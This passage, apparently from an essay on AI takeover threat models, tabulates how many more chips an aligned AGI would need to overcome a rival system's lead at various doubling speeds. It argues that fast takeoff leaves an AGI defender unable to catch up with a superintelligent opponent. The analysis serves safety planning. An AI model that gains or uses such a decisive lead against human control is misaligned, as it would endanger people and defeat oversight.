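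|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times as many |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2.8 times as many |
| 2 weeks | About 90 times | 9.5 times as many |

The first row is roughly today's pace, and the last is the pace reached by the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion. At today's pace, an aligned AGI with twice as many chips could overcome a three-month lead. At the fastest pace, it would need nearly ten times as many, and that multiple would grow with every further doubling as long as r stayed above 1.

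The distinction between AGI and superintelligence therefore matters most when the step from one to the other takes years and the defenders keep a large advantage in resources. If the step takes weeks, an aligned AGI would soon either become a superintelligence too or fall so far behind that extra chips could not make up the difference. In a war between two superintelligences, the defender would still have to protect people and get its operators' permission, but it would no longer be trying to copy strategies it couldn't understand.
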